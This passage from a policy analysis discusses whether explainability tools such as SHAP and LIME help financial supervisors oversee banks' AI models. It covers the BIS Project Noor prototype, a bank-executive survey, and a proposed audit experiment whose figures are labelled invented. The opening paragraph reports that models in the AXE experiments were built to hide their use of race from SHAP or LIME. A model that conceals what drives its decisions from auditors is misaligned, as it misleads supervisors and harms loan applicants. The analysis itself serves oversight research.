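The FSI paper raises much the same concern, citing Bordt and colleagues, so it and the German office differ less over the tools than over what to do with them. The German office's doubts apply most strongly to explanations that a company computes and hands over. If assessors choose the method, run it on the model themselves and also compare outcomes, the company has fewer ways to influence the result, but it could still build the model to behave well under the chosen test. The models in the AXE experiments, for example, were built to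 hide their use of race from SHAP or LIME.

### What Project Noor has produced

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor* describes a prototype for examining the AI models that banks use, which the BIS is developing with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, Britain's FCA and the Saudi Central Bank. Supervisors could use it to verify a model's transparency, assess its fairness and test its robustness.

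Noor appears to have published neither a prototype nor a report of results, so it offers no evidence yet on whether explanations help supervisors. The project page, last updated in August 2025, still describes the work as ongoing and says the project "will prototype" the latest techniques. Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project* describes a plan to consult AI companies and banks over 12 months.

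The plan addresses one of the main theoretical objections, because a supervisor with an independent tool would not have to let the bank choose what the explanation covers. Noor also covers fairness and robustness, which supervisors can test without explanations. The BIS Innovation Hub says it will not set definitive standards and banks remain responsible for explaining their models. The prototype's effect on oversight will depend partly on whether it gets direct access to a bank's model or works from data the bank selects.

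Supervisors will also need staff who can use explanations. According to Central Banking, these staff don't have to be able to build advanced models, but they need enough technical knowledge to challenge the firms that do. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues make the same point and add that even an inherently interpretable model can be hard to understand.

### Do explanations make black boxes acceptable?

The insurance guidance supports the sceptics on one point. If a supervisor makes deployment conditional on Shapley values or LIME, the tool helps get an opaque model deployed, and the insurer can meet the condition without showing that anyone has used the tool to find a fault. However, the IAIS is describing a possibility, not models that supervisors have approved. The UK survey shows that the same firms often use both black boxes and explanations, but it does not show that they would have chosen simpler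 models if SHAP did not exist.

Many banks and some supervisors might still want opaque models if no explanations were available. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* reports a survey of 300 banking executives in 31 countries, carried out in June and July 2026 and sponsored by the technology companies SAS and Microsoft. The 63% said they would *consider* less transparent AI in return for better performance, which is weaker than the headline suggests. Only 18% said their banks had fully working, embedded AI governance. The FSI paper also supports sometimes accepting an opaque model because it performs better, even when the explanation is inadequate.

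The same executives expect fewer people to be involved. Ten per cent said their banks already let AI make credit or risk decisions autonomously at scale, and 76% expected this within five years. A feature list beside each refusal is of little use as a safeguard if no loan officer reads it. Its main readers would then be refused customers and the staff who validate the model.

Accepting an opaque model is sensible when the firm has shown a real gain over a simpler one, has compared outcomes across groups, and can withdraw the model if it fails. An explanation can then help by pointing validators to the features that deserve a closer look. Accepting the model is harmful when the explanation replaces those tests. By that standard, the FSI proposal is safer than only requiring firms to run LIME or SHAP, because it requires better performance and continued testing. It would be safer still if it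 also required results by group.

A supervisor could test which kind of acceptance is more common by giving bank validators or examiners files on 200 credit models, half of which contain faults planted by researchers. Only some of the reviewers would get feature-importance explanations. The figures below are invented.

| | Without explanations | With explanations, if they inform | With explanations, if they mainly reassure |
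|---|---|---|---|
| Sound models approved, out of 100 | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| Faulty models approved, out of 100 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Overall approval rate | 55% | 65% | 65% |
| Faulty models as a share of those approved | 36% | 31% | 38% |

Explanations raise the approval rate from 55% to 65% in both cases, so a higher approval rate alone would not show that they did harm. If explanations inform the reviewers, 20 more sound models are approved and no more faulty ones. If they mainly reassure the reviewers, ten more of each are approved, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a faulty model does compared with the good a sound one does. A lender might benefit from those extra approvals while its applicants end up worse off.

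Supervisors could look for the same pattern in real approvals by recording which explanations a firm submitted, whether the model went into use, and any faults found within, say, three years. Medical regulators already have some of this information. Lin and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 40 of 691 AI devices, mostly because of software problems. Researchers could check whether devices with explanations were recalled more or less often than similar devices without them. The comparison would be imperfect because manufacturers may add explanations to riskier products, and nobody learns about the faults of a model that a reviewer rejected. The Bank of England and the FCA could get a first answer with less work by asking firms in their next survey how many models they rejected, repaired or withdrew in the past year because of an explanation, and how many because of another test.
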